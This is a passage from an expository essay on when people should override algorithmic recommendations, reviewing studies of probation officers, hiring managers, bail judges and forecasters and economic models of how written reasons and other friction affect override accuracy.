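Officers may also be thinking of rare, serious crimes that barely affect a count of all arrests. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012), a Canadian study of a widely used questionnaire called the LS/CMI, examined general, violent and sexual reoffending separately. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, staff overrode the result for 35% of 1,905 people convicted of sex crimes and 15% of 24,245 others, and prediction became worse for every type of reoffending. Wormith and colleagues found that staff had relied partly on characteristics unrelated to risk.

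Other studies of this family of tools have found similar results. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, staff overrode 15.4% of results, raising the risk level in 94% of those cases, and the adjusted levels generally predicted less well. A general habit of caution can't be the whole explanation, because in Guay and Parent's *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018), 144 of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level and prediction still suffered. The decline is not always large. Cohen and colleagues cite a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio in which it was small enough to be due to chance.

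### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring data also have the selective-labels problem, because no one can observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because training took weeks and half the workers who left did so within 99 days. The test seemed to work, since its introduction lengthened stays by about a quarter.

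For each person hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went without a job. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that group of applicants. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two posts, and the manager hires one of each. Two greens are left without a job, so the yellow hire counts as two exceptions. If the manager had hired both yellows, each would have counted as three exceptions, for a maximum of six. The exception rate is therefore two out of six, or a third. The average rate in the study was 22%.

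Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation above average hired workers who stayed for about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better staff. The comparison judges managers only on the people they hired, so it doesn't need the missing outcomes for those they didn't.

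Some managers may have had unusually weak greens to choose from. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and the firm hired in a later month. Greens hired later stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with reds chosen ahead of them, greens stayed 14% longer and yellows 12% longer. This recovers only part of the missing evidence, because applicants who were still available and eventually hired may differ from those who were never hired.

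The data didn't include job offers either. If every green turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow, the hire was wrongly counted as an exception. The result held when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many greens as posts, where this is less likely. They also had output per hour for a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's impressions may be worth more in complex jobs, or where the manager goes on to work with the person hired.

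On average, managers who often overruled the test did worse than those who seldom did, but many individual decisions to overrule it could still have been right.

### Bail judges, and the few who beat the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses selective labels most directly. It examines 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. A tool scored each defendant and recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it for any reason. Of the defendants the tool would have released, 12% stayed in jail, while 54% of those it would have detained went free.

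Counting the overrides that turned out well would overstate the judges' skill. The study's figures imply that about 29% of the defendants released against the recommendation missed court or had a new arrest, so about 71% caused no recorded trouble. But most defendants cause no trouble, even those with high scores, so a judge who released high-scoring defendants at random would also often look right. It is more useful to compare the defendants the judges released with those the score would have released instead.

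Angelova and colleagues therefore hold the release rate constant. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare her results with those of a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who wants to release more people than the tool's designers do, but ranks defendants in the same order as the score, will match the rule. Her results can be better or worse than the rule's only if she disagrees with the score about which defendants are riskier. The comparison separates disagreement about how many defendants to release from disagreement about which ones are risky, which looked identical in Kentucky's court files.

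The rule's 80% includes some people whom the judge jailed, so the data don't show how they would have behaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers rely on the fact that defendants reached judges more or less at random, as in the sentencing studies. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases show how nearly all of that group behaves. The researchers plot the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against that judge's release rate, fit a straight line, and extend it to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeat this for a series of score cut-offs.

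Without the lines, assuming the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant would have shown only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the score. With them, the estimate is 90%. About 69% of judges did worse than choosing defendants at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error. Overall, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with using the score at the same release rates. The defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released.

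These percentages are shares of judges. They don't mean that 90% of overrides were wrong.

As the retailer's case shows, a person who overruled a model may have been aiming at something other than the outcome it predicts. That objection is weaker for bail than for sentencing, because the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results also barely changed when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, only violent arrests, or all misconduct weighted by its cost to society.

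The remaining 10% of judges beat the score. This wasn't just luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. They overrode the score at least as often as the other judges did. To find the source of their advantage, the researchers built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the information in the original score. The better judges outperformed their imitation, which suggests that they had noticed something relevant that the score left out. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else influenced their decisions was mostly noise.

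In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants just after a different defendant, out on release, was arrested for a serious violent crime, although that arrest was not evidence about the defendants before them. These differences are less certain than the main result because the researchers put a judge in the better group unless she had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the score, so some judges in that group probably did worse too.

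A rule that adds the same work to every override could discourage both groups equally. Public scrutiny, which also exposes decision-makers, had little lasting effect on judges facing re-election. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that these judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but soon returned to their earlier behavior. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

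### When the system gets better

All these studies tested people against fairly simple tools. The final version of the bail study (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) is recent, but the point score it examines predates the pandemic. Current AI systems can use far more information, and simple arithmetic shows why it is harder to be right when overruling a more accurate system.

Suppose an official senses that something is off in 60% of the cases where the recommendation is wrong, and also in 10% of the cases where it is right. That is a useful instinct. She overrides whenever she has it, and each decision has only two options, so an override is right exactly when the recommendation was wrong. These are the results for 1,000 cases:

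| Accuracy of the system | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Override accuracy | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 80 | 60% | 84% |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 40% | 87% |
| 95% | 30 | 95 | 24% | 88.5% |

Her instinct is equally good in every row. Following it improves decisions with the weakest system but worsens them with the other two, because more accurate systems leave fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to wrongly override. For more than half of her overrides to be right when the system is 80% accurate, she must be more than four times as likely to sense that something is off when the system is wrong as when it is right. That ratio must exceed nine at 90% accuracy and 19 at 95%.

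In practice her instinct won't stay the same. If she used to catch errors by noticing a pattern in the file, a better system will probably learn that pattern, and she will catch fewer of the errors that remain. But she keeps any advantage that comes from knowing things that never reach the file, as long as the better system is trained on the same file. The bail score already predicted misconduct among released defendants about as well as a much more sophisticated algorithm did, so a better formula using the same data would probably not have matched the best judges.

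Context can matter with medical AI too. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions improved professional radiologists' average accuracy only when the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient.

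## How costly should an override be?

Any rule that makes overriding harder will prevent some mistakes, such as many of the probation officers' increases in risk level, and some good corrections, such as those of the few bail judges who did better than the score. The balance depends on how much work the rule adds and on what the officials believe and care about. A small model makes this exact by treating the written reason as extra effort that an override requires.

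### The written reason as a price

Suppose a decision has two options, and an official is thinking about overriding the recommendation. What she does depends on four quantities:

- g is the true expected gain from overriding: the chance that the override is right minus the chance that the recommendation is right. An override that is right 75% of the time has a g of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.
- b is her overconfidence, the amount by which she overestimates g.
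- s is how much she cares about the outcome, measured here as the number of minutes she would work to turn a wrong decision into a right one.
- c is the cost of writing the reason, also in minutes.

She overrides when s(g + b) > c, or equivalently when g > c/s − b. If her agency cares only about accuracy, it wants her to override whenever g > 0. The two rules match when c = sb. At that value of c, she drops every override that would do harm on average and keeps every one that would help.

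For an official with an s of 20 and a b of 0.5, the written reason should take ten minutes. A weak override, right only 30% of the time, has a g of −0.4, but she sees it as a gain of 0.1, worth two minutes of work. She would make it if it took no time, but she won't write for ten minutes. A strong override, right 75% of the time, seems to her certain to be right and worth 20 minutes, so she writes the reason.

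If she is not overconfident, b is zero and an override should carry no added burden. She already avoids harmful overrides, so a form can only prevent good ones. With the ten-minute form, she would give up every override that is right 75% of the time or less.

Officials also differ in how much they care. The table shows three who are equally overconfident (b = 0.5) and face the same ten-minute form.

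| Minutes she would work for a right decision (s) | Apparent worth of a weak override | Apparent worth of a strong override | Effect of the form | Right price for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 minutes | 4 minutes | She drops both | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | She drops only the weak one | 10 minutes |
| 200 | 20 minutes | 200 minutes | She keeps both | 100 minutes |

The first official would drop even an override that was certain to be right, because she would value it at only 4 × (1 + 0.5) = 6 minutes. The third fills in the form and makes her weak overrides anyway. A form long enough to prevent those would stop the other two officials from overriding at all.

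An agency normally has to require the same effort from everyone who overrides the system. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem for a uniform tax on a product that shoppers overvalue. In a competitive market with no harm to third parties, the best tax equals the average overvaluation among people who are only just willing to buy. By analogy, if officials care equally about outcomes, the effort required should reflect the average overconfidence of those who are only just willing to override, not the overconfidence of the most stubborn official.

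The formula c = sb also holds only if an official is equally overconfident about all her overrides. If she is surest where she is most often wrong, requiring a written reason may deter her good overrides before her bad ones. Both kinds of mistake must also be equally serious, and writing the reason must take effort but never change her mind.

### Overriding takes work even without a form

An official can accept a recommendation without studying the case, but to override it she usually has to form her own view. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows that this extra effort alone can make a rational person accept advice too often. In its model, she accepts unless her own chance of being right exceeds the system's by more than the effort divided by the stakes, where the stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort is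 worth 2 and the stakes are 20, she accepts a system that is right 80% of the time even when she would be right 88% of the time. This is the price model with b at zero, and it requires her to know both chances accurately.

A written reason adds to that effort. The agency should therefore add friction equal to sb minus the work that overriding already takes, which can be negative. If checking a file takes an hour and staff are only slightly overconfident, the agency would do better to make overriding easier, or even to reward it.

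Holstein and colleagues tested rewards with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. An AI suggested an answer for each photograph, and participants could accept it or choose for themselves from 16 categories. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 3 more if they had chosen it themselves. A third also earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 6 more if they had chosen it themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

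Participants accepted 51% of suggestions with no bonus, 13% with the uniform bonus and 20% with the targeted one. Accuracy was 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%, respectively. The fall in acceptance is far too large to be chance. The differences in accuracy are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from noise with 60 people in a group, although the paper reports them as significant. The uniform bonus also encouraged people to game it. People in that group opted to answer for themselves and then entered the AI's suggestion anyway at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% among people with no bonus.

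Rewarding people for accepting the system's answer can also make decisions worse. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who follows the AI whenever her confidence in her own answer is below a cut-off. Rewarding her for relying on the AI raises the cut-off, so she gives up some answers that were more likely to be right than the AI's. Penalising reliance lowers the cut-off, so she keeps some answers that were less likely to be right than the AI's. Requiring a reason only for overrides works like the reward, because it makes accepting more attractive relative to overriding.

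### Counting the time

So far the agency has cared only about accuracy, but time that officials spend writing is time they can't spend on other cases. Suppose a ten-minute form maximises accuracy and 380 overrides remain. Making the form a minute longer would deter some borderline overrides, which are right about half the time, so accuracy would barely change. If it deters ten of them, the office saves 100 minutes but spends an extra 370 on the rest, so the form should be shorter. If it deters 50, the office saves 500 minutes and spends an extra 330, so the form should be longer. The best length can therefore be above or below sb, depending on how many overrides are borderline.

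Research on American health insurance has measured how much required paperwork discourages a choice. For some expensive drugs, a patient's insurer pays only if the doctor first fills in a form justifying the prescription, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Otherwise the patient pays the full cost. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) studied this requirement in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, using the random assignment of some members to drug plans. The requirement reduced use of a drug by 26.9%. Of the patients who didn't get the drug because of the requirement, half got a related drug and half got none. Without these requirements, drug spending would rise by $96 per member per year and paperwork costs would fall by $10.

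The paperwork costs little compared with the spending it prevents. But some of the patients who went without a drug may have needed it, so lower spending doesn't necessarily mean better treatment. The figures also can't be applied to decision-support systems, because the doctors were asking for a drug to be paid for, not overruling a recommendation. They do show that an ordinary form can deter about a quarter of the choices it applies to.

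### Similar override rates, different accuracy

An invented example shows why an agency needs to know which overrides it is deterring. An office handles 10,000 cases, and the system is right in 9,200 of them. Officials want to override it in 1,000 cases. Of these overrides, 300 are strong (right 75% of the time) and 700 are weak (right 30% of the time).

If overriding takes no effort, the strong overrides correct 225 errors and introduce 75, a net gain of 150. The weak ones correct 210 and introduce 490, a net loss of 280. The office then makes 9,200 + 150 − 280 = 9,070 right decisions, fewer than the 9,200 it would have made by always following the system.

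The office could introduce well-aimed friction, which deters 80% of the weak overrides and 20% of the strong ones, or blunt friction, which deters 60% of each. A second office is identical except that 700 of its overrides are strong and 300 are weak.

| | Overrides, mostly weak office | Right decisions, mostly weak office | Overrides, mostly strong office | Right decisions, mostly strong office |
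|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free overriding | 1,000 | 9,070 | 1,000 | 9,430 |
| Well-aimed friction | 380 | 9,264 | 620 | 9,456 |
| Blunt friction | 400 | 9,148 | 400 | 9,292 |
| No overriding | 0 | 9,200 | 0 | 9,200 |

In the first office, the two kinds of friction leave almost the same number of overrides (380 and 400), but the well-aimed kind produces 116 more correct decisions.

A requirement that deters the same share of good and bad overrides always produces a result between those of free overriding and a ban. In the first office, a ban would do better than this requirement without anyone having to write reasons, while in the second, free overriding would do better by 138 decisions. A requirement can do better than both only if it deters a larger share of bad overrides than of good ones.

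Even a form that deters weak overrides more than strong ones achieves little in the second office. If each reason takes ten minutes, officials there spend about 103 hours writing and gain 26 right decisions, or roughly four hours for each. The first office gains 194 for about 63 hours, or roughly 20 minutes each. The second office's small gain would also disappear if the form deterred 30% of the strong overrides instead of 20%, because the total number of right decisions would fall to 9,421, slightly below the total with no form.

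Requiring a written reason can also deter more strong overrides than weak ones. If careful officials give up easily while overconfident ones readily write reasons, a form in the first office might deter 80% of the strong overrides and only 20% of the weak ones. Overrides would fall from 1,000 to 620, and right decisions from 9,070 to 9,006.

Allcott and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with health labels on sugary drinks. The labels reduced demand on average, as intended, but had more effect on people who were already less biased towards such drinks. They estimate that the labels slightly increased overall welfare if sugary drinks were untaxed and reduced it if the drinks were already taxed at the best level. These estimates depend on strong assumptions about how to measure bias. More generally, an average effect in the right direction doesn't show whether the right people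 changed their behaviour.

### Paperwork as a deliberate cost

Economists who study delegation have found that an agency can sensibly choose to make its own staff waste time. In their models, a principal, such as an agency, leaves a decision to an agent, such as an official, who knows more about the case but wants something slightly different. The price model also covers this situation, because an official who simply likes overriding behaves the same way as one who overestimates the gain from it.

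*Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2017) studies burdens that a principal, such as an employer, imposes on an agent without directly benefiting from them. Economists call this money burning, and the paper's main example is bureaucratic procedures. A fine would discourage the same choices without waste, since the principal would keep the money. But employers usually can't fine staff for a decision or cut their pay below some minimum. The paper shows that when pay has such a floor, the best contract can include paperwork for some actions even if the employer can also pay bonuses.

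Paperwork is more likely to be worthwhile when the principal cares more about the choice than the agent does. Ambrus and Egorov connect this with the common impression that large organisations are more bureaucratic. In the price model, such an agent is an official with a small s. A few minutes' extra work is enough to change her behaviour, but she is also the official who most readily drops good overrides.

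The result holds when the agent is well informed and the principal can require different amounts of paperwork for different actions, so it doesn't justify every required form. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives sufficient conditions for the best arrangement to include such waste. It also identifies cases in which a simple cap on the agent's choice is best if waste is ruled out.

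### A default, a gap and some freedom

Most delegation models assume the principal knows how often each kind of case will arise. An agency with a new system may not know this. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines which rule minimizes the worst possible loss for a principal without that knowledge.

In their model, the decision is a number, such as the size of an investment. The best figure for the principal lies between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows it. He always wants a figure higher than that by a fixed amount, which the principal knows. Her loss is the square of the distance between the chosen figure and her best one, and she can't use money to influence him.

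Under the best rule, the agent can always choose the default but never a figure just above it. Beyond this gap, he can choose freely within a range, but the principal sets the range's limits by lottery, and some outcomes of the lottery allow only the default.

Suppose the agent wants a figure 0.5 higher than the best one. The default is then about 0.41, and the gap, where the agent may not choose a figure, runs from there to about 0.59. When the best figure is 0, the agent wants 0.5 and would choose a figure inside the gap if allowed, since any of them is closer to 0.5 than the default is. Because of the gap, the agent stays at the default unless the case for a higher figure is strong enough to make a big step attractive. He and colleagues compare this to a university dean who authorises a standard salary offer and approves a much higher range only for exceptional candidates.

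The lottery is essential because, with a fixed rule, the principal can't improve on the better of two extremes, complete freedom and no freedom. In the example, either extreme has a worst-case loss of 0.25, and the best lottery reduces it to about 0.17. An agency that copied the default and the gap but left out the lottery would get no better guarantee than by giving its officials complete freedom. But few courts or hospitals could defend drawing lots to decide whether a judge or doctor may depart from a recommendation.

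In *Prior-Free Delegation*, an earlier paper that He and colleagues' work incorporates, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) let the disagreement between principal and agent vary from case to case. Where it is small, the best rule can give the agent what he wants. Where it is larger, the rule responds to his report but adds randomness, and where it is largest, the rule treats all cases alike. Like paperwork, the randomness hurts both sides but makes exaggeration less attractive. This result requires that the principal know the agent's preferences and that the disagreement steadily grow or shrink across cases.

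These models suit sentence lengths, doses and sales forecasts, where a departure can be large or small. Fildes and Goodwin found that small changes to forecasts did little good, which fits the idea of a gap where small departures would be, although the forecasters were poorly informed as well as biased. The idea doesn't apply when the only options are release and detention, because every departure is the same size.

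*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) deals with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a child protection agency wants to investigate a report when the risk of harm is above 40%, but a social worker, who finds investigations laborious, wants to do so only above 60%. The system puts the risk at 50%. If the social worker's own knowledge will change that estimate to 30% or 70%, the agency should let him decide, because it would agree with him in both cases. If his knowledge will change the estimate only to 45% or 55%, the agency should decide without him, because it would want to investigate in both cases and he would not investigate in either.

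Xu shows that delegating a decision is better than making it directly only if the agent's information could lead the agent to choose either option and the principal, with the same information, would agree each time. Keeping a human in the loop for every case can therefore make decisions worse. The result holds when the principal knows the agent's preferences and the quality of the agent's information, which an agency rarely does.

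If a reviewer can judge the proposed decision itself, a much simpler rule works. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) describes a model in which an agent examines several possible solutions and proposes one, and the principal accepts it only if its quality passes a threshold. With the right threshold, she can expect at least half of what she would have obtained by searching herself, however different the agent's interests are. She needs to know how many solutions he examined and to see the quality of the one he proposes. A written reason could in principle reveal the quality of an override, but the physicians who read the Chicago doctors' short entries usually could not judge it from them.

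### When a recommendation changes what people want

A recommendation informs an official, but it can also make her afraid to disagree. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this fear as an extra personal loss she suffers when she overrides the system and is wrong.

Suppose a judge thinks that releasing a defendant who then misbehaves is three times as bad as jailing one who would have behaved. She should release anyone whose chance of misbehaving is up to 25%, the point at which the expected harm of the two choices is equal. If a bad release against the system's advice would also bring her personal trouble, and she considers that trouble twice as bad as jailing someone who would have behaved, such a release becomes five times as bad in total. Her cut-off for going against the system's advice then falls to about 17%.

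If a recommendation to detain raises her estimate for one defendant from 15% to 20%, she should still release him by her original standard. But she jails him because the recommendation, which was meant to change only her belief, has also changed what she wants and lowered her cut-off.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that a larger personal loss makes people follow recommendations more often and make worse decisions. When the loss is extreme, they override only if they are certain. Advice can then be worse than no advice, because an official who would be right 80% of the time alone, but is never certain, may follow a system that is right 70% of the time. These results hold for an official who interprets the recommendation correctly and otherwise wants what the principal wants.

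Fear of overriding the system can come from audits, lawsuits or the ordinary tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains. It is often stronger for some overrides than for others. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against advice may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a malpractice claim. Recording a reason can add to the fear.

Trouble after a failed override has an advantage over writing time as a deterrent, because it falls only on overrides that go wrong. The official who would work just four minutes for a right decision dropped weak and strong overrides alike when each required a ten-minute form. Suppose there is no form, but she expects trouble equivalent to ten minutes' work if an override fails. She thinks her weak overrides have a 45% chance of failing, so the expected trouble is 4.5 minutes, far more than they seem worth to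 her, and she drops them. She feels certain of her strong overrides, so she expects no trouble from them and keeps them.

McLaughlin and Spiess find that the penalty does only harm, because their official is not overconfident. For overconfident staff, some accountability for bad results may address the overconfidence more directly than a longer form. But the agency has to see the results, and in bail it sees only the mistakes made by releasing people. A judge who fears only those mistakes will detain too many people.

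Designers can reduce the distortion without changing the penalty. If officials are afraid to override one recommendation, McLaughlin and Spiess show that the system should generally give it less often. They prove this for small penalties, when the official and the system have independent information beyond the facts they share. The system can also make no recommendation when it is uncertain. If officials face no penalty in those cases, some policy of this kind will do at least as well as the better of the official alone and the system alone.

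## Does having to give a reason improve the judgement?

In the price model, writing a reason takes effort but never changes the official's mind. Many supporters of the requirement hope that it will, by making her reread the file.

Requiring a written reason can reduce overrides by deterring staff or by making them think. The drop in overrides can look the same either way, but the two effects call for different designs. If the requirement only deters staff, the agency doesn't need the reasons, and making staff wait a few minutes would work as well. If it makes them think, the wording and timing of the question matter, and the agency should probably also ask those who accept the recommendation.

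### Asking forecasters for a reason

Paul Goodwin's *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) reports the closest laboratory test. He gave people statistical forecasts for series that followed a regular pattern except when a special event, such as a sales promotion, disturbed it. A known event is a good reason to change the forecast, but changes at other times usually do harm because the person is reacting to random movement.

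Goodwin tried three procedures. One left the statistical forecast in place unless the person explicitly asked to change it. Another required people to give a reason for the change by clicking on a list. In the third, people gave the size of the change, such as "plus 40 units", instead of a new forecast.

*The Design Features of Forecasting Support Systems and their Effectiveness* (Fildes, Goodwin and Lawrence, 2003) reports that having to request an adjustment to a forecast significantly reduced damaging adjustments, and having to pick a reason reduced them further. Neither step stopped people from adjusting when the forecast clearly needed it, and both improved accuracy. Asking for the size of the change helped less.

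This result supports the requirement, which mainly deterred changes that were not worth making. But the same result could occur without any extra thought, since a click or two may be enough to put off a forecaster who expects to gain little from a change. Fildes and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement may have worked simply because recording a reason took effort.

Two details of the experiment support that reading. People who only had to ask for a change made fewer bad adjustments, even though they explained nothing. Stating the size of the change, which draws attention to the departure from the forecast without adding a step, was the least successful of the three methods. These details aren't conclusive, because a question can also make someone pause.

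The good adjustments in this experiment were also unusually easy to recognise. In an office, a sound override may rest on a colleague's half-confirmed report, and filling in a form to explain it could seem hardly worth the trouble.

In a contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, Goodwin repeats that documenting reasons can reduce needless changes, but notes that research on such adjustments comes mostly from laboratories.

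### A ban and a warning

Other kinds of friction have worked less well. In *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011), 130 business students in Sydney forecast a product's demand over 41 months. Nine of those months had a promotion that the statistical forecast did not account for. In seven others, the only news was gossip, such as a sales manager's gut feeling about his staff's mood. Nothing special happened in the remaining 25.

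One group could adjust the forecasts freely. For a second group, the software blocked adjustments of up to 31 units for steady products and 51 for erratic ones, because small changes are usually reactions to noise. A third group saw a warning if they tried to change a forecast when there was no promotion, or left it alone when there was one, but they could press a button to go ahead anyway.

The adjustment rates below are the product of the shares the researchers report at each step. The errors are average percentage errors, measured against demand before random noise is added.

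| | Adjusted, ordinary months | Adjusted, gossip months | Adjusted, promotion months | Error, ordinary | Error, gossip | Error, promotion | Error, all months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecast alone | – | – | – | 19.6 | 22.4 | 30.2 | 22.4 |
| Free adjustment | 21% | 51% | 76% | 22.9 | 26.3 | 22.7 | 23.4 |
| Small changes banned | 15% | 39% | 61% | 24.7 | 33.5 | 28.9 | 27.1 |
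| Warning | 16% | 39% | 88% | 22.8 | 25.4 | 23.5 | 23.4 |

The ban cut the overall adjustment rate from 38% to 29%, and forecasts became less accurate. It discouraged useful changes as well as useless ones, and it also led to larger changes. In gossip months, students responded to two thirds of the refusals by entering a bigger number, and 79% of those numbers made the forecast worse.

The ban closely resembles a rule that He and colleagues derived for delegation, which stops the agent from choosing figures in a range beside the default. Their agent knows the best figure exactly, so he goes beyond that range only when he has a strong case, but students went beyond it even when they had only a rumour to go on.

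The warning had little effect, good or bad. Students advised not to adjust adjusted anyway 77% of the time in ordinary months and 78% in gossip months. Goodwin's question in 2000 also took only a moment, but it came before people had settled on a change, whereas the warning came afterwards. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people may resent a challenge to a decision they have already made. They also suspect that a terse warning influences people less than a colourful story does.

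These conclusions depend somewhat on what the forecasts are measured against. When they are measured against actual demand, which includes noise, the ban did about as well as free adjustment (25.4% versus 25.1%) and the warning did better (22.4%). The researchers prefer to measure against underlying demand because nobody can forecast noise.

No group beat the untouched statistical forecast overall by either measure, although the students knew something useful. If they had made the free group's changes in promotion months and none in the others, their error would have been about 20.8%. The students didn't learn to do this with practice. The software refused fewer changes as the months went by because the students had learned how to avoid refusals, but their forecasts improved no more than the free group's.

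### Who will read the reason?

The forms in the forecasting experiments had no real audience. Outside the laboratory, a supervisor, a colleague or a court may read what an official writes. Psychologists call this prospect accountability and have long studied how it affects judgement. In their review of the research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people more careful and self-critical only under fairly special conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves. They must not know what the audience thinks, and they must believe that it is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how they reached their opinion and has a legitimate reason to ask.

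People who must explain a judgement tend to adopt their audience's opinion when they know it. If they learn of the requirement only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they did.

Most override forms meet these conditions poorly. The agency reveals its opinion by setting a default, so an official can please the agency by agreeing. The box for a reason also appears only after she has rejected the recommendation. Staff who use the system every day expect the box, which makes the timing less of a problem, but they also know they can avoid it by accepting. Some reasons are also more likely to be read than others. In a well-known antibiotic trial, the doctors' reasons went into the patient's record, but many override reasons go into a log that few people open.

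Thinking harder doesn't always produce a better answer either. In some of the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, people who were held accountable gave more weight to useless information, such as when predicting a student's grades from a description padded with irrelevant facts. People who expect questions may not want to seem to have ignored anything. Demanding thoroughness could well encourage the probation officers' mistake of citing facts that the score had already counted.

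The most relevant evidence on computer advice is more favourable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and less likely to follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted.

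In an earlier simulation by Mosier and colleagues, a faulty automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish people who follow the computer without looking at the contrary evidence from people who see that evidence and follow the computer anyway. Accountability seems better suited to correcting the failure to look. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in Skitka's study, participants' belief that computers make better decisions was only weakly related to whether they followed wrong instructions, which suggests that inattention was the larger cause.

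But the students in Skitka's study had to answer for agreeing with the aid as well as for disagreeing. Requiring a reason only for overrides gives people no new incentive to look at the evidence before they accept the aid's recommendation.

What people have to answer for also matters. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people estimated a value from several clues. Some expected to justify how they reached their judgements, while others expected an assessment of their results. Having to justify the process helped when the clues added up, as the points do in a bail score. It gave no advantage when the clues interacted, as when two drugs are dangerous only in combination. The researchers' explanation is that justification encourages people to work out explicit rules,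 which suits additive problems but doesn't help with judgements that rest on remembering similar cases.

The participants weren't overriding a computer, so the findings apply only indirectly to override forms, but they do suggest a problem. Simple scoring rules already combine clues better than people do. If officials are most useful in cases that the usual scoring doesn't fit, requiring them to explain their method may improve their ability to combine clues, which is the part of their judgement the agency needs least.

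### Reasons made up afterwards

Explaining can also make a judgement worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated at 0.55 with experts' rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Among students who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, the correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler argue that people asked for reasons pick features that are easy to put into words, whether or not those features shaped their liking, and then change their opinion to match.

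People also give reasons that can't be the true ones. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position. Experts do this too. Fildes and Goodwin retell how a Nobel laureate published a theory to explain an oddity in an economic graph, and the oddity turned out to be an arithmetic error.

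The harm appears mainly with things that are hard to describe, such as tastes and faces. On problems that people can reason through in words, explaining often helps. In 2011, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled the results of many experiments and found that people who explained their thinking as they worked tended to do better than people who worked in silence, while thinking aloud without explaining made no difference.

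The effect of requiring a reason for an override depends largely on how easily the person can put what they know into words. Writing "Patient already tolerates this drug" is unlikely to distort anything. An experienced nurse who feels that a patient looks wrong will find her reason harder to explain. She may abandon a good override because she can't defend it, or defend it with a measurement that had little to do with her worry. In the second case the decision may still be right, but the record will mislead anyone who tries to learn from it.

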